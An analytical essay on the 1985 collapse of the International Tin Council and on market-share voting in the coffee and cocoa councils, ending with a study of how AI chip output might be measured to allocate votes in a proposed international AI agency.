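| Tin in its own name | 52,540 |
| Tin it controlled in the names of banks and brokers | 26,845 |
| Forward purchases | 63,504 |
| Tin left to value and probably sell, after adjustments | 120,819 |

The first two rows already exceed Rogers's limit by more than 16,000 tonnes. The last row equals about eight months of world consumption. Every £1,000 fall in the price reduced the value of that tin by about £121 million.

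### Prices, brokers and mines after the halt

The price of tin fell from £8,330 a tonne on 23 October to about £6,000 within weeks and below £4,000 by March 1986. The London Metal Exchange required its members to settle their outstanding contracts at £6,250 and did not resume tin trading until June 1989. One broker, a subsidiary of Malaysia's state mining company, went into liquidation, and six others withdrew from trading on the exchange floor.

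Only Brazil's average production cost was below £4,000. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its mines and lost 5,000 jobs, and its earnings from tin exports fell by 60 per cent. Thailand closed 40 per cent of its mines and lost 8,500 jobs. Bolivia's output dropped by more than a third in a year. More than 20,000 Bolivian miners eventually lost their jobs, and some turned to the drug trade.

The halt caused only part of this. Bolivia's output had been falling since 1977, and the council's purchases had kept some high-cost mines open. But prices fell further than they would have in an ordinary slump, because buyers expected the creditors to sell a huge stock of tin. The price recovered after the producers' association introduced export quotas in March 1987. It reached 93 per cent of its pre-crash level by April 1989, then fell again.

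### Price policy, oversight and missing members

The best-supported explanation is that the council kept its price floor too high. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986), an article in the *IDS Bulletin*, concludes that commodity agreements can survive only if they price realistically and control a large share of production. The exchange rate is a weaker explanation. Rogers cites the economists Anderson and Gilbert, who suggest that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising. But it would have held only as long as the dollar rose, and the council had chosen to set its prices in one currency and borrow in another.

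Weak oversight of the manager explains the size of the debts better than it explains the failure. The quarterly reports members received on the buffer stock were edited and arrived months late. Rogers argues that a less skilful manager would have run out of money sooner and owed much less. The manager was supposed to defend the floor price for as long as he could, and better reports would not have removed the tin surplus. But with better reports, members might have stopped him while the council could still pay its debts.

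The absence of some members also did harm, though the lost funding mattered less than it might seem. The extra 10,000 tonnes that governments had planned to finance would have absorbed the average surplus for less than seven months. SUNS reports that officials from developing countries and UNCTAD thought a proposed international fund for commodities could have prevented the collapse. With more money, the Council could have defended the same floor price for longer, but only by buying more unwanted tin.

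Producers outside the agreement did more damage. If Brazil had kept its 1984 exports at their 1983 level, nearly 5,000 fewer tonnes would have reached the market, about 70 per cent of what the manager bought that year. But Brazil was too small a producer in 1982 to account for the manager's purchases of more than 50,000 tonnes that year. Its later growth mainly made it harder for the manager to resell the tin.

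### How did the votes divide?

Mallory names several governments' positions but gives no vote totals. The last column below is an interpretation of the treaties, because the sources do not record which procedure the council followed each time.

| Proposal | Recorded positions and result | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price range, late 1981 | Approved | Simple distributed majority |
| Give members fuller reports on the buffer stock, 1983 | Britain and the European Community in favour; no agreement | Simple distributed majority |
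| Lower the floor, 1985 | Canada in favour, Malaysia against; no change | Simple distributed majority |
| Let the manager trade below the floor, March 1985 | Approved | Simple distributed majority |
| Accept a £550 million loan from the banks, December 1985 | Rejected | Guarantees from the governments |
| Set up a company to take over the tin and debts, March 1986 | Most members gave conditional support; Indonesia and Thailand refused | Money from the governments |

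Producers had asked for a 20 per cent increase in 1981 and got 6.85 per cent, so consumers had some influence even though they did not stop the increase. In 1983 the Community's members held roughly 560 of the consumers' 1,000 votes, on the earlier estimate. If they had all voted for fuller reports, they would have carried the consumers' side, so producers probably blocked the proposal. But the Community's members may have disagreed among themselves, or nobody may have called a vote.

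Mallory ranks the voting rule third among the fundamental causes of the collapse. He says that changing the floor price took two-thirds of the votes on each side, so Malaysia could block a cut alone. But Article 8 of the treaty lists price changes among the decisions that needed only a simple distributed majority.

Malaysia had about 405 votes and needed 500 to block a simple majority, so it needed Thailand, Indonesia or perhaps two of the smaller producers to vote with it. It may well have had that support, but no source confirms this.

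The voting rule mattered even less to the failure of the rescue in March 1986. The new company was to sell the tin over three years, with an original budget of £200 million from governments, £50 million from brokers and £20 million from banks. Indonesia's share was £15 million, which it said was more than the plan was worth to it. Indonesia and Thailand refused to pay. Mallory calls this a veto, but the treaty gave the other members no power to make them contribute to a rescue company, so a lower voting threshold would not have produced the money.

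### Could another rule have saved the council?

The council could have stopped the purchases, but the treaty made it easier to continue them. Under Article 29, the executive chairman could suspend buffer stock operations between sessions, but he had to call a session within 14 days. If that session reached no decision, operations resumed. The council also had to review any suspension at least every six weeks, and the suspension ended unless the council renewed it. Producers with 500 votes could therefore restart the purchases even if every consumer objected.

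A separate procedure for changes in exchange rates had the same bias. Any member could request an immediate session to review the floor price, and the chairman could suspend operations until the council met. If the council did not agree on new prices, the old ones stayed.

Consumers could veto bank loans, because the council had to approve the terms. On the same estimate, the Community's members could have blocked a loan by themselves. But the manager could make forward purchases without a new decision unless the council voted to restrict them. Roughly two-thirds of the council's gross liabilities were to brokers, so most of its debts probably came from dealings that consumers could not stop without the producers' agreement.

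Reversing the default would have helped consumers more than changing the size of the majority. If a suspension had lasted until both sides voted to end it, consumers with 500 votes could have kept it in force. But those consumers could then have ended price support in any slump, which would have left producers with little reason to join.

Pooling the votes would have been less reliable, because it would have helped mainly if the consumers had been united. Mallory names only Canada among the consumers as recommending a cut before the collapse, and many consuming governments had political reasons not to quarrel with producers.

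Automatic price cuts, like those in the 1980 cocoa agreement, would also have avoided deadlock. If the tin treaty had cut its floor price by the same proportion, about 3.6 per cent, after any year of very large purchases, there would have been one cut for 1982 but probably none for 1983 or 1984, when purchases were much smaller. A single cut of that size would have been too small to remove the surplus.

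By 1985 even a vote to cut the price might have come too late. The council controlled about 79,000 tonnes of tin by October, so a 10 per cent cut from £10,000 a tonne would have reduced the value of its tin by £79 million and might have led the banks to make their demands sooner. It needed to cut the price in 1982 or 1983, but Mallory records no proposal to do so. The voting rule and its defaults probably made the debts larger, but they do not explain why governments with a veto over loans let the policy continue for three years.

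### Why the members did not have to pay

The creditors' contracts were with the council, which had almost nothing left. A British order of 1972 protected the council from most lawsuits, though not from enforcement of arbitration awards. J.H. Rayner, a metal broker, won a £16.2 million arbitration award in June 1986 but could not collect it. Rayner and other creditors then sued the member governments.

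In *J.H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* and the related cases, the creditors argued that the council had no legal existence apart from its members. They argued that even if it did, the members were liable alongside it, as partners in a firm can be, or were the real parties to its contracts because it had acted as their agent. The governments replied that the council was a separate legal body and had made the contracts on its own behalf.

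The Court of Appeal sided with the governments by two to one in 1988. Lord Justice Kerr compared the members to a company's shareholders, who can control it by vote without owing its debts. Lord Justice Nourse dissented, reasoning that the treaty did not settle the question and that, under international law, an organisation's separate legal personality did not remove its members' liability. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed the creditors' appeal in October 1989.

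The broker Maclaine Watson, which also brought one of the cases against the governments, tried to make the council claim the money from its members. It asked the courts to appoint a receiver, an outsider who would take over any right the council had to demand contributions. The courts refused because any such right came from the tin treaty, which Parliament had not made part of English law.

Earlier tin agreements included a clause that members were not liable for the council's debts without their consent. The Sixth Agreement had no such clause, and its rules for winding up the council did not cover a buffer stock with more debts than assets. Article 2 made a government liable to the council for any guarantee it gave, up to the amount of the guarantee. That supports the view that members were not automatically liable for anything more, but the agreement had no explicit rule to that effect.

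Limited liability probably explains little of what happened before October 1985. It can encourage reckless voting, because a member that benefits from a high price risks only its contribution. But the chairman had told members that they would have to cover any shortfall, and the courts had not yet ruled otherwise. Some governments were also willing to pay. The day after the rescue failed, Britain's trade minister told Parliament that his government had been prepared to accept its share of the liabilities (Hansard, 1986).

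In December 1989 the creditors who had sued the governments accepted £182.5 million, between a third and two-fifths of what they claimed. Britain and Japan paid more than their proportionate shares to close the gap, and no government admitted liability. Together the governments paid almost as much as the £200 million they would originally have put into the rescue company, which might have limited the fall in tin prices.

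## What do market-share votes decide now that commodity bodies no longer manage markets?

The coffee and cocoa councils cannot run up debts like the tin council's, because their treaties now forbid them to borrow. The 2007 coffee agreement also limits each member's liability to its contributions. The coffee organisation must put both limits in its contracts, and anyone who deals with it is presumed to know them. The Sixth Tin Agreement had no such clause.

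The councils no longer set quotas or run buffer stocks, but each side still has 1,000 votes, divided mainly by market share.

### Statistics, studies, projects and appointments

The 1994 coffee agreement dropped export quotas and left the organisation to collect statistics and hold consultations. Under the 2007 agreement, the council approves the budget, appoints the executive director, and chooses which projects and studies come first. It can require members to report their production, stocks and taxes, but it has little power over those that don't. If a member sends nothing for two years and gives no explanation, the council may take "initiatives" to encourage it to report.

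The cocoa council does similar work. When its economics committee expects a surplus or a shortage, the council can recommend remedies, but these must leave competition in place. Votes also matter less in choosing the chair, because in both organisations the post alternates each year between an exporter and an importer.

Even technical decisions can affect what members pay. The coffee council sets the factors that convert roasted and soluble coffee exports into their equivalent in green beans. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026), Brazil's delegate asked how a review of these factors would change contributions, and the organisation's chief economist replied that the effect would probably be small. A simple calculation supports his answer. If a tenth of Brazil's exports were soluble coffee, cutting the soluble factor by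 10 per cent would reduce Brazil's votes by about two and its contribution by about £2,400.

### A higher majority for smaller decisions

| | Coffee, 2007 | Coffee, 2022 | Cocoa, as amended in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If consensus fails | 70 per cent of the votes cast on each side | 70 per cent of the votes cast on each side | Two-thirds of the votes cast on each side |
| Contributions follow | Votes | Trade, with a minimum payment | Votes |
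| Unpaid members lose their votes after | Six months | Six months | About three months |
| Membership at risk after | No fixed period | 21 months | Two years |

Under all three texts, the council must first seek consensus. None requires unanimity, and the coffee texts set no time limit for doing so. When consensus fails, the coffee council now needs a larger majority than it did when it managed the market. In 1983 a simple distributed majority was enough to appoint the head of the organisation, and export quotas needed only two-thirds on each side. Now every coffee decision that comes to a vote needs 70 per cent. A high threshold is easier to accept when failure to agree would delay a study than when it would cause the price of coffee to collapse.

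Seeking consensus can give a large member considerable power to delay decisions. At the same working group meeting, in February 2026, the secretariat proposed revising the organisation's financial and staff rules for the 2022 agreement. Brazil's delegate argued that the group had no mandate to discuss them, and the chair postponed the question. The group had already deadlocked over the terms of a new board for companies and civil society groups.

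### What a vote costs

Under the 2007 coffee agreement, each member pays a share of the administrative budget equal to its share of the 2,000 votes. In 2025/26 each vote cost £1,216. Gabon, whose recorded exports were zero, owed £6,080 for its five basic votes, while the EU's 666 votes cost about £810,000.

A cap on votes therefore also limits what a large member pays. The cocoa agreement exempts the EU from its cap, so with the votes it held in October 2021, the EU would have paid 46 per cent of the budget. If the 400-vote cap had applied to the EU, Russia would have had roughly 397 votes and owed nearly 20 per cent of the budget, instead of just over 2 per cent. Small importers thus had a financial reason to let the EU hold most of the importers' votes.

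The EU and Brazil together pay just over half of the coffee budget, and either can block a budget it thinks too large. Brazil's delegate told the working group that countries were not prepared for higher contributions, and pointed to the sugar organisation, which had cut its budget and staff. Article 20, which governs the budget, has no rule for a year in which the council fails to approve one. A member that wants to keep the staff and the statistics therefore has a reason to compromise with those that want to spend less.

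### Fourteen suspensions and Brazil's extra votes

In October 2025, the International Coffee Council left fourteen exporters in persistent arrears out of its second distribution of votes. Brazil's total rose from 325 votes to 358, mostly because it gained a share of those exporters' 70 basic votes.

Brazil could already block decisions before the suspensions. Article 14 requires 70 per cent of the exporters' votes, so a member needs only a little over 30 per cent to block a decision, and Brazil had 32.6 per cent (325 of 998 votes, the total being short of 1,000 because of rounding). The suspensions raised its share above a third, which would have given it a veto even under a two-thirds rule.

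| If every eligible exporter votes | All 42 exporters | Without the fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| Can Brazil alone block a decision at 70 per cent? | Yes | Yes |
| Could Brazil alone block a decision at two-thirds? | No | Yes |
| Can Brazil alone prevent a quorum by staying away? | No | Yes |
| Fewest exporters able to carry their side | 7 | 6 |
| Fewest exporters able to block without Brazil | 5 | 4 |

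Brazil's new power comes from the quorum, which still requires members with two-thirds of the votes on each side. When Brazil had 325 votes, the other exporters had enough for a quorum without it. Now they have 642, which is too few. By staying away, Brazil can postpone a decision to the next session without voting against it. Brazil already had a veto, so this adds little except the ability to hold up all the council's decisions at once.

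The other large exporters also gained votes. Colombia, Vietnam, Indonesia and India together had 295, just too few to block a decision, and now have 322.

The International Coffee Organization billed exporters for the extra votes they gained from the suspensions, according to a table of unpaid contributions it published in March 2026. India owed £72,960 for the year, which is the charge for 60 votes, although it would have had only 55 without the suspensions. At the same rate, Brazil's 33 extra votes cost it about £40,000. The fourteen suspended exporters owed nothing for 2025/26 but still owed about £423,000 from earlier years.

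A member that loses its voting rights but not its membership must keep paying, and the other members get its votes without paying more. In March 2026 Russia could not vote, but it still owed £100,928 for its 83 votes that year. Japan's votes rose from 99 to 139 for the March session, but its contribution was still based on 99.

The executive director may overlook a debt of up to £1,000, or 5 per cent of the member's contribution if that is more. Burundi owed £992 from earlier years and kept its six votes. Tunisia owed £1,175 and lost all twelve of its own. (The 2025/26 contributions did not count yet, because they were less than six months late.)

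Brazil still had 358 votes in March 2026. The International Coffee Organization's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for the council's session at the end of September lists another redistribution of votes, so the number may have changed since. If suspended exporters pay their debts, they get their basic votes back, and most of those votes come from the largest exporters.

### Is the 2022 coffee agreement in force?

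The 2007 agreement still applied in the spring of 2026. The International Coffee Organization's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2025) extends it until 1 February 2028, unless the 2022 agreement takes effect sooner. Governments have until 31 July 2027 to ratify the 2022 agreement.

A list from the International Coffee Organization (2026) shows that by 24 March the countries that had ratified held 28.3 per cent of the exporters' votes and 16.7 per cent of the importers', well short of the two-thirds needed on each side. (The 15.2 per cent given earlier for importers matches the total without Norway.)

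The EU holds 66.6 per cent of the importers' votes for this purpose, so the agreement cannot reach two-thirds without it. In February the EU's delegate expected ratification by the end of 2026. Brazil holds 27.4 per cent of the exporters' votes. Without Brazil, the exporters' total would be only 55.5 per cent even if every other exporter that had signed also ratified, so in practice the agreement probably needs Brazil too. Senado Notícias' *Acordo atualiza regras do setor cafeeiro e reduz contribuição do Brasil* (2026) reports that the Brazilian Senate's foreign relations committee approved the agreement on 11 August and sent it to the full Senate.

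The cocoa amendments also needed members' acceptance. According to NewsGhana's *EU Parliament Backs Cocoa Deal Promising Living Income for Farmers* (2026), the European Parliament gave its consent on 29 April, and the deadline for formal ratification was June. The 2010 agreement was due to expire in September 2026. The amendments would make it permanent, with a review every five years.

### Separating contributions from votes

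The 2022 coffee agreement would base votes on the value of a member's trade as well as its volume. Contributions would no longer depend on votes. Under the text published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, each member would pay according to its combined exports and imports, again with half the weight on volume and half on value. Every member would pay at least 0.25 per cent of the budget, which is what five basic votes cost now.

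Contributions are not capped, and the EU's total includes trade between its own states, which helps to explain how the agreement could lower Brazil's bill. Brazil now pays about 17.9 per cent of the budget. If the new rule counted only exporters' exports and importers' imports, Brazil would pay about 20 per cent, judging by volume alone and using the EU's July 2025 import average. But the rule also counts the coffee that importing members sell on, and Brazil would pay less than it does today if that trade exceeded about 24 million bags a year. If all of those bags were the EU's, its share of the budget would rise from a third to about 44 per cent, while its votes would still be capped at 666.

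Some members expect to pay more, and the organisation has been working on transitional arrangements for the exporting and developing countries among them. The 2022 agreement also makes the current treatment of long-term debtors a treaty rule. After 21 months of arrears, the council must suspend a country's membership and spread its contribution among the others. Companies and civil society groups could join as affiliate members, who pay an annual fee and can advise but not vote.

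### Why did governments keep the formula?

Cost sharing may explain why members left the market-share voting formula alone for so long. They needed a way to divide the budget, and the formula used trade figures they already collected and accepted. But cost sharing doesn't explain why the 2022 agreement kept market-share voting, because that agreement no longer divides the budget by votes. Its drafters even made the formula more elaborate by adding the value of trade.

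Changing the formula would also take many votes from members that could block or hinder the change. If each side divided its votes equally, Brazil would fall from 358 votes to about 36 and the EU from 666 to about 143. The EU alone could stop a new agreement from reaching two-thirds of the votes under the old formula, and Brazil could make it very difficult. Members renegotiated part of the bargain in 2022, and four years later the result was still waiting for ratification. Slow parliaments may explain much of that delay, but the delay is unlikely to encourage anyone to propose a bigger change.

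Governments may tolerate unequal votes because the votes no longer decide anything important, and the unpaid bills give some support to this explanation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo lost its six votes over a debt of £4,686, and Cuba lost five over £6,395. When the council allocated quotas, an extra 100,000 bags was worth nearly $18 million a year, so a government had far more reason to keep its vote. But some of the suspended countries may have had trouble paying because of war, sanctions or shortages of foreign currency, and five votes would rarely have won anyone a quota even in the 1980s.

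Governments adopted the formula for coffee in 1962, when the council was about to limit exports that some countries depended on, so low stakes cannot explain why they accepted it. Small exporters accepted far fewer votes than Brazil because the quotas promised them a higher price and because exporters as a group could block any proposal from the importers. This suggests that a government may accept few votes on an important matter if it expects to gain from the agreement and its side has a veto. Low stakes explain only why countries that no longer get a higher price in return have not pressed harder for equal votes.

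## Could semiconductor output be measured well enough to carry votes?

The coffee and tin councils could base votes on trade figures because a bag of coffee or a tonne of tin is easy to weigh and normally comes from one country. Governments that wanted to divide votes the same way in an international AI agency would need a similar product to count. The most likely candidate is the specialised computer chip, because training and running the most capable AI systems takes huge numbers of them.

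In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each product under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. With so few companies to ask, counting chips should be easier than counting tin from small mines in South-East Asia, but deciding which country made a chip is much harder.

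### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI systems use. By January 2026 a close successor, the B300, brought in most of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The B200 is still the better example because there is a detailed estimate of what it costs to make.

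Nvidia, an American company, designs the B200 but does not manufacture it. The factories that make it, called fabs, need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of the world's fabs, explains that the densest chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, on round wafers 12 inches across. Each Nvidia B200 chip has two large logic dies and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, much of it from South Korea. TSMC packages the dies and the memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Other companies, in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere, build the finished chips into servers.

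The costs below come from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, except the last row, which is the remainder.

| Part of the B200 | Main location | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | Taiwan | $900 |
| Memory | South Korea | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Taiwan | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | Taiwan and South Korea | $1,000 |
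| Other parts and testing | Various | $500 |

Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI's $6,400 cost estimate leaves out research, software and server assembly. Epoch AI had to estimate most of the inputs, including the share of dies that work, because the companies do not publish them.

### Which country gets the credit?

Suppose a chip sells for $35,000, all its memory comes from South Korea, and all its dies and packaging come from Taiwan. A treaty could credit the chip to countries in at least four ways.

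| Rule | United States (%) | Taiwan (%) | South Korea (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place where the logic dies were made | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nationality of the designer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value added | 82 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Chip exports | 0 | 91 | 9 | 0 |

Crediting a chip to the country where it is fabricated would be closest to the tin council's rule, which credited a country with what it mined, regardless of where the ore was smelted. This would also be fairly easy to check, because a fab cannot move. But it would give South Korea nothing for the most expensive component and the United States nothing for the design. The credit for a B200 would also shift to the United States if TSMC made the same dies in Arizona.

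Crediting chips to the designer's country looks simple for Nvidia but not for every company. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops its Trainium chips with help from outside firms, including Taiwan's Alchip. Epoch AI attributes the chips to Amazon, which is reasonable for a study of who uses components, but Taiwan might not accept that as a way to allocate votes. A company's nationality can also be unclear. The OECD study gives the example of STMicroelectronics, which is incorporated in the Netherlands and has its legal headquarters in Switzerland and fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian.

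Value added is what a company receives for its product minus what it pays other companies for inputs. Nvidia keeps about $28,600 of the $35,000, which is why the United States gets 82 per cent. South Korea's share includes about $760 for memory lost in packaging, so it would earn slightly more credit if Taiwan's packaging plants spoiled more of its memory. (The estimate is rough, because the price of each component also covers equipment and materials from other countries, including the Dutch machines.)

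If the treaty counted only manufacturing costs, South Korea would get 57 per cent of the credit, Taiwan 35 per cent and the United States almost nothing. Both versions are defensible. Nvidia's profit partly reflects a shortage of chips, so counting it as output seems odd, but leaving out the whole margin assigns no value to the design.

The export rule counts the memory twice, first when South Korea exports about $3,660 worth to Taiwan for each working chip, and again when Taiwan exports the finished chip. Each country's share also depends on the value that Taiwanese customs records. If that were the manufacturing cost instead of the sale price, Taiwan's share would fall from 91 to 64 per cent. If Mexico turned the chip into part of a server and exported that, its customs officers would record a computer, and Mexico would earn no credit for chips.

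### Who makes logic chips and memory?

The OECD counted the fabs in production in September 2025. Its figures are for monthly capacity, in millions of wafers, converted to a standard 8-inch size. (The OECD calls Taiwan "Chinese Taipei".)

| Type of chip | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, below 20 nanometres | Taiwan, 1.55 | United States, 0.84 | China, 0.39 |
| Mature logic, 20 nanometres and above | China, 4.23 | Taiwan, 2.48 | Japan, 1.24 |
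| DRAM and NAND, the main kinds of memory | South Korea, 4.58 | China, 2.37 | Japan, 2.21 |

A nanometre figure is a rough label for how densely a fab can pack circuits, and the choice of cut-off would decide which producer had the most votes. Taiwan would have four times as many proportional votes as China if only advanced logic counted, but China would have more if all logic counted, because its capacity is about 4.6 million wafers to Taiwan's 4.0 million.

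Taiwan's lead is larger in the most advanced chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of chips in the 3-to-5-nanometre range at about 90 per cent, and most of TSMC's fabs for these chips are in Taiwan. Taiwan might not be able to take its seat at all, but that is a separate problem.

Even these categories contain few AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 per cent of 3-to-5-nanometre wafers in 2025. That is roughly 75,000 standard-size wafers a month, less than 3 per cent of the advanced logic capacity in the table. Votes based on advanced logic capacity would mostly reflect the production of chips for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers.

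Memory and packaging would be better guides, because the same four companies used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's type of advanced packaging. But the OECD's memory figures do not separate high-bandwidth memory from other memory. The OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers*, the classification behind the database, divides chips into logic, memory, analog and "others", although a B200 combines logic and memory in one package.

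The order could also change soon. If every fab announced or under construction goes into production, US capacity in advanced logic will rise from 54 to 72 per cent of Taiwan's. Some of those fabs will probably never open, since companies often delay or cancel such projects. In 2024 ams-OSRAM scaled back a plant in Malaysia that one database had listed as very likely to start production that year.

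### Wafers, chips, sales or computing power?

Suppose one country makes a million older AI chips a year, each with one die, and another makes 500,000 newer ones with two dies each. A wafer yields 40 working dies in both countries. The older chip sells for $10,000. The newer one sells for $35,000 and does four times as much computing.

| Unit | Older-chip country (%) | Newer-chip country (%) |
|---|---|---|
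| Wafers | 50 | 50 |
| Chips | 67 | 33 |
| Sales value | 36 | 64 |
| Computing power | 33 | 67 |

The industry already measures capacity in wafers, but the number of wafers a fab can process is a poor guide to its output. The OECD notes that this measure ignores the type of chip, the size of the die and the share of dies that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies of the size used in a B200, which needs two. If votes were based on wafer capacity, a country would earn the same number whether 40 per cent of those dies worked (24 dies, enough for 12 chips) or 70 per cent did (42 dies, enough for 21).

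Even counting chips requires a definition. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 6 million chips of the B200's generation outside China. Epoch AI explains that he was counting dies, so the number of packaged chips was 3 million. If a treaty did not specify which to count, a producer could double its reported output by counting dies instead of packaged chips.

Sales value allows a council to add logic and memory together, but it changes with prices. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. A country making a constant share of that memory would have received about a fifth more credit, partly because each chip used more memory and partly because prices rose.

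Computing power is closest to what an AI agency would care about. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. But chips differ in what they do well. A new chip may be twice as fast as an H100 at one kind of arithmetic and four times as fast at a less precise kind, so members would have to agree on a test and revise it as AI systems changed. Memory chips do no calculating, so the council would also need a separate rule to give South Korea credit for the ones it makes.

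Refined tin is easier to measure than chips. The tin Malaysia sold in 1956 was the same metal it sold in 1982, and a tonne from Bolivia could replace a tonne from Thailand, so a council could add up several years of output and compare countries. Coffee varies more, which is one reason to count value as well as volume, as the 2022 coffee agreement does. But coffee does not improve the way chips do. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the B200, which came out about two years later, has 192.

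### What customs records leave out

Customs officers classify goods by an international list of codes. The list has codes for processors and for memory chips but none for AI chips, so an AI chip can share a code with the processor in a washing machine. Officers may also record an AI chip as a computer part if it is mounted on a circuit board, or as a computer if it is built into a server.

*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller 2025) shows how much these records leave out. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, but reports importing only $40 billion worth a year. Miller estimates that another $50 billion worth arrives inside phones, computers and other goods. His figures are approximate because they assume that the American share of world chip use matches the country's share of world economic output, but the gap is too large to be explained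 by that assumption alone.

Some of the recorded trade is also misleading. Intel and Texas Instruments make chips in the United States, send them to countries such as Malaysia and the Philippines for packaging, and bring them back. Malaysia therefore appears as a large exporter of chips made in American fabs. The United States also exports more chips to South Korea than it imports from it, although South Korea is one of the largest chipmakers. If votes followed net exports, this trade would increase the United States' votes and reduce South Korea's.

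Re-exports inflate the total as well. United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong counts as an export twice. Recorded chip exports came to about $800 billion in 2023, well above the industry's total sales of $627 billion in 2024. The coffee figures have a similar problem with trade inside the European Union.

Detailed trade data can still show which countries lead in particular products. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* uses them to compare 75 types of chip and finds that the leading exporter varies by type. It also finds that nine countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United States, dominate trade in chipmaking equipment and materials. The Netherlands could fairly argue that its machines matter more to AI than many countries' chips, but a formula that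 counted only chips would give it no votes for those machines.

### Company accounts and trade secrets

Because customs data are so poor, Epoch AI starts from company accounts. It splits Nvidia's revenue from AI chips by chip model and divides each amount by an estimated price. In the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia earned $111 billion from computing products. That would be 3.2 million chips at an average price of $35,000, or 2.8 million at $40,000.

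Epoch AI could check this method against the chief executive's figure of 3 million. Its estimate of 2.54 million was about 15 per cent lower. An error of that size would matter in a vote. If a country were due 300 of 1,000 proportional votes and the council undercounted only that country's output by 15 per cent, the country would get 267.

Estimates of factory capacity disagree more. The OECD compared Samsung's website with two commercial databases. The website listed eleven processes for making logic chips, from 3 to 180 nanometres. One database listed five and the other eight, and each included some that Samsung did not list. The OECD also thinks its figures probably understate China's capacity, because Chinese companies have little reason to reveal it. Some new investments in Chinese factories appeared in commercial databases only after the press had reported them.

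These estimates come from outsiders, but a government can require a company to report its actual output. Because TSMC makes most of the relevant dies, a council could learn a great deal from its production records alone. Secrecy is therefore a weaker objection to chip-based votes than it first appears, as long as the main producing governments cooperate. The OECD publishes totals for whole economies partly to protect individual companies, but a national total reveals a company's output if that company makes nearly all of the country's advanced chips. Members might have to let a small group of inspectors see the records and publish only the votes.

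Governments would also have reasons to misreport their output. They could overstate it to gain votes, or understate it to hide their progress from rivals, even though that would mean fewer votes. The tin and coffee councils could compare an exporter's figures with those of its customers, but AI chips that a country made and used at home would leave no foreign record.

### Smuggled chips and certificates of origin

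The United States has barred exports of many AI chips to China since 2022, which gives smugglers a reason to send them through other countries. If inspectors counted chips at the fab, smuggling would not change the producers' votes, because it happens after the chips leave. But it would distort votes based on purchases. Suppose members buy 5 million chips a year, and one country records purchases of 500,000 but secretly passes 100,000 of them to another. The first country would have 100 of every 1,000 proportional votes instead of 80.

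A certificate of origin, like those in the coffee trade, could help with part of this. It could name the country where a fab made the dies, and inspectors could compare it with the fab's records. Unlike a coffee bean, a chip can also carry its own serial number. If two certificates listed the same serial number, at least one would be false. Belfield suggests giving advanced chips unique identities, recording them in a registry, and using random audits to check who has them.

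But governments would first have to agree on what "origin" means. If a chip were made in Texas and packaged in Malaysia, one customs authority could list its origin as the United States and another as Malaysia. A certificate could record both steps and the source of the memory, but governments would still have to decide how much credit each country deserved. The certificate also would not show where the chip went after its first sale. To find that out, inspectors would need to use the registry and visit data centres.

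### Averaging when output doubles every year

The coffee council averages four years of trade, which works well when harvests fluctuate around a fairly steady level. AI chip output has been growing much too fast for such an average to work well. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates, reports that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

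In a slower case, output doubles every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8. A newcomer makes nothing for three years, then 4 units in the fourth, half of that year's output. Its share of the four-year total is only 27 per cent. With no basic votes, it would hold 267 of the producers' 1,000 votes if votes were based on the four-year total, compared with 500 if they were based on the last year alone.

If output kept doubling and the newcomer kept making half of it, its share would rise to 12/30, or 40 per cent, after another year, 47 per cent after two and 50 per cent after three. It would wait three years for votes that matched its output, and by then the industry would be eight times as large.

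Growth actually makes the averaging less unfair to newcomers, because the latest year makes up more of the total.

| Industry output over four years | Newcomer's share of the four-year total (%) |
|---|---|
| Constant: 8, 8, 8, 8 | 12.5 |
| Doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8 | 27 |
| Growing 3.3 times a year: 1, 3.3, 10.9, 35.9 | 35 |

These figures assume that the council adds up quantities, as the coffee council does. If it averaged each year's percentages instead, the newcomer would have 12.5 per cent in all three cases. The newcomer would have fewer votes if the council counted chips rather than computing power, because each generation of chips is faster and the number of chips therefore grows more slowly than their computing power.

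Using only the latest year would give the newcomer its 50 per cent, but one fab's delay or a temporary export ban could then shift many votes. A council could instead average over perhaps two years, which would give the newcomer 4/12, or 33 per cent. Chip production has no frosts or uneven harvests to smooth out, so there is no good reason to copy coffee's four-year average.

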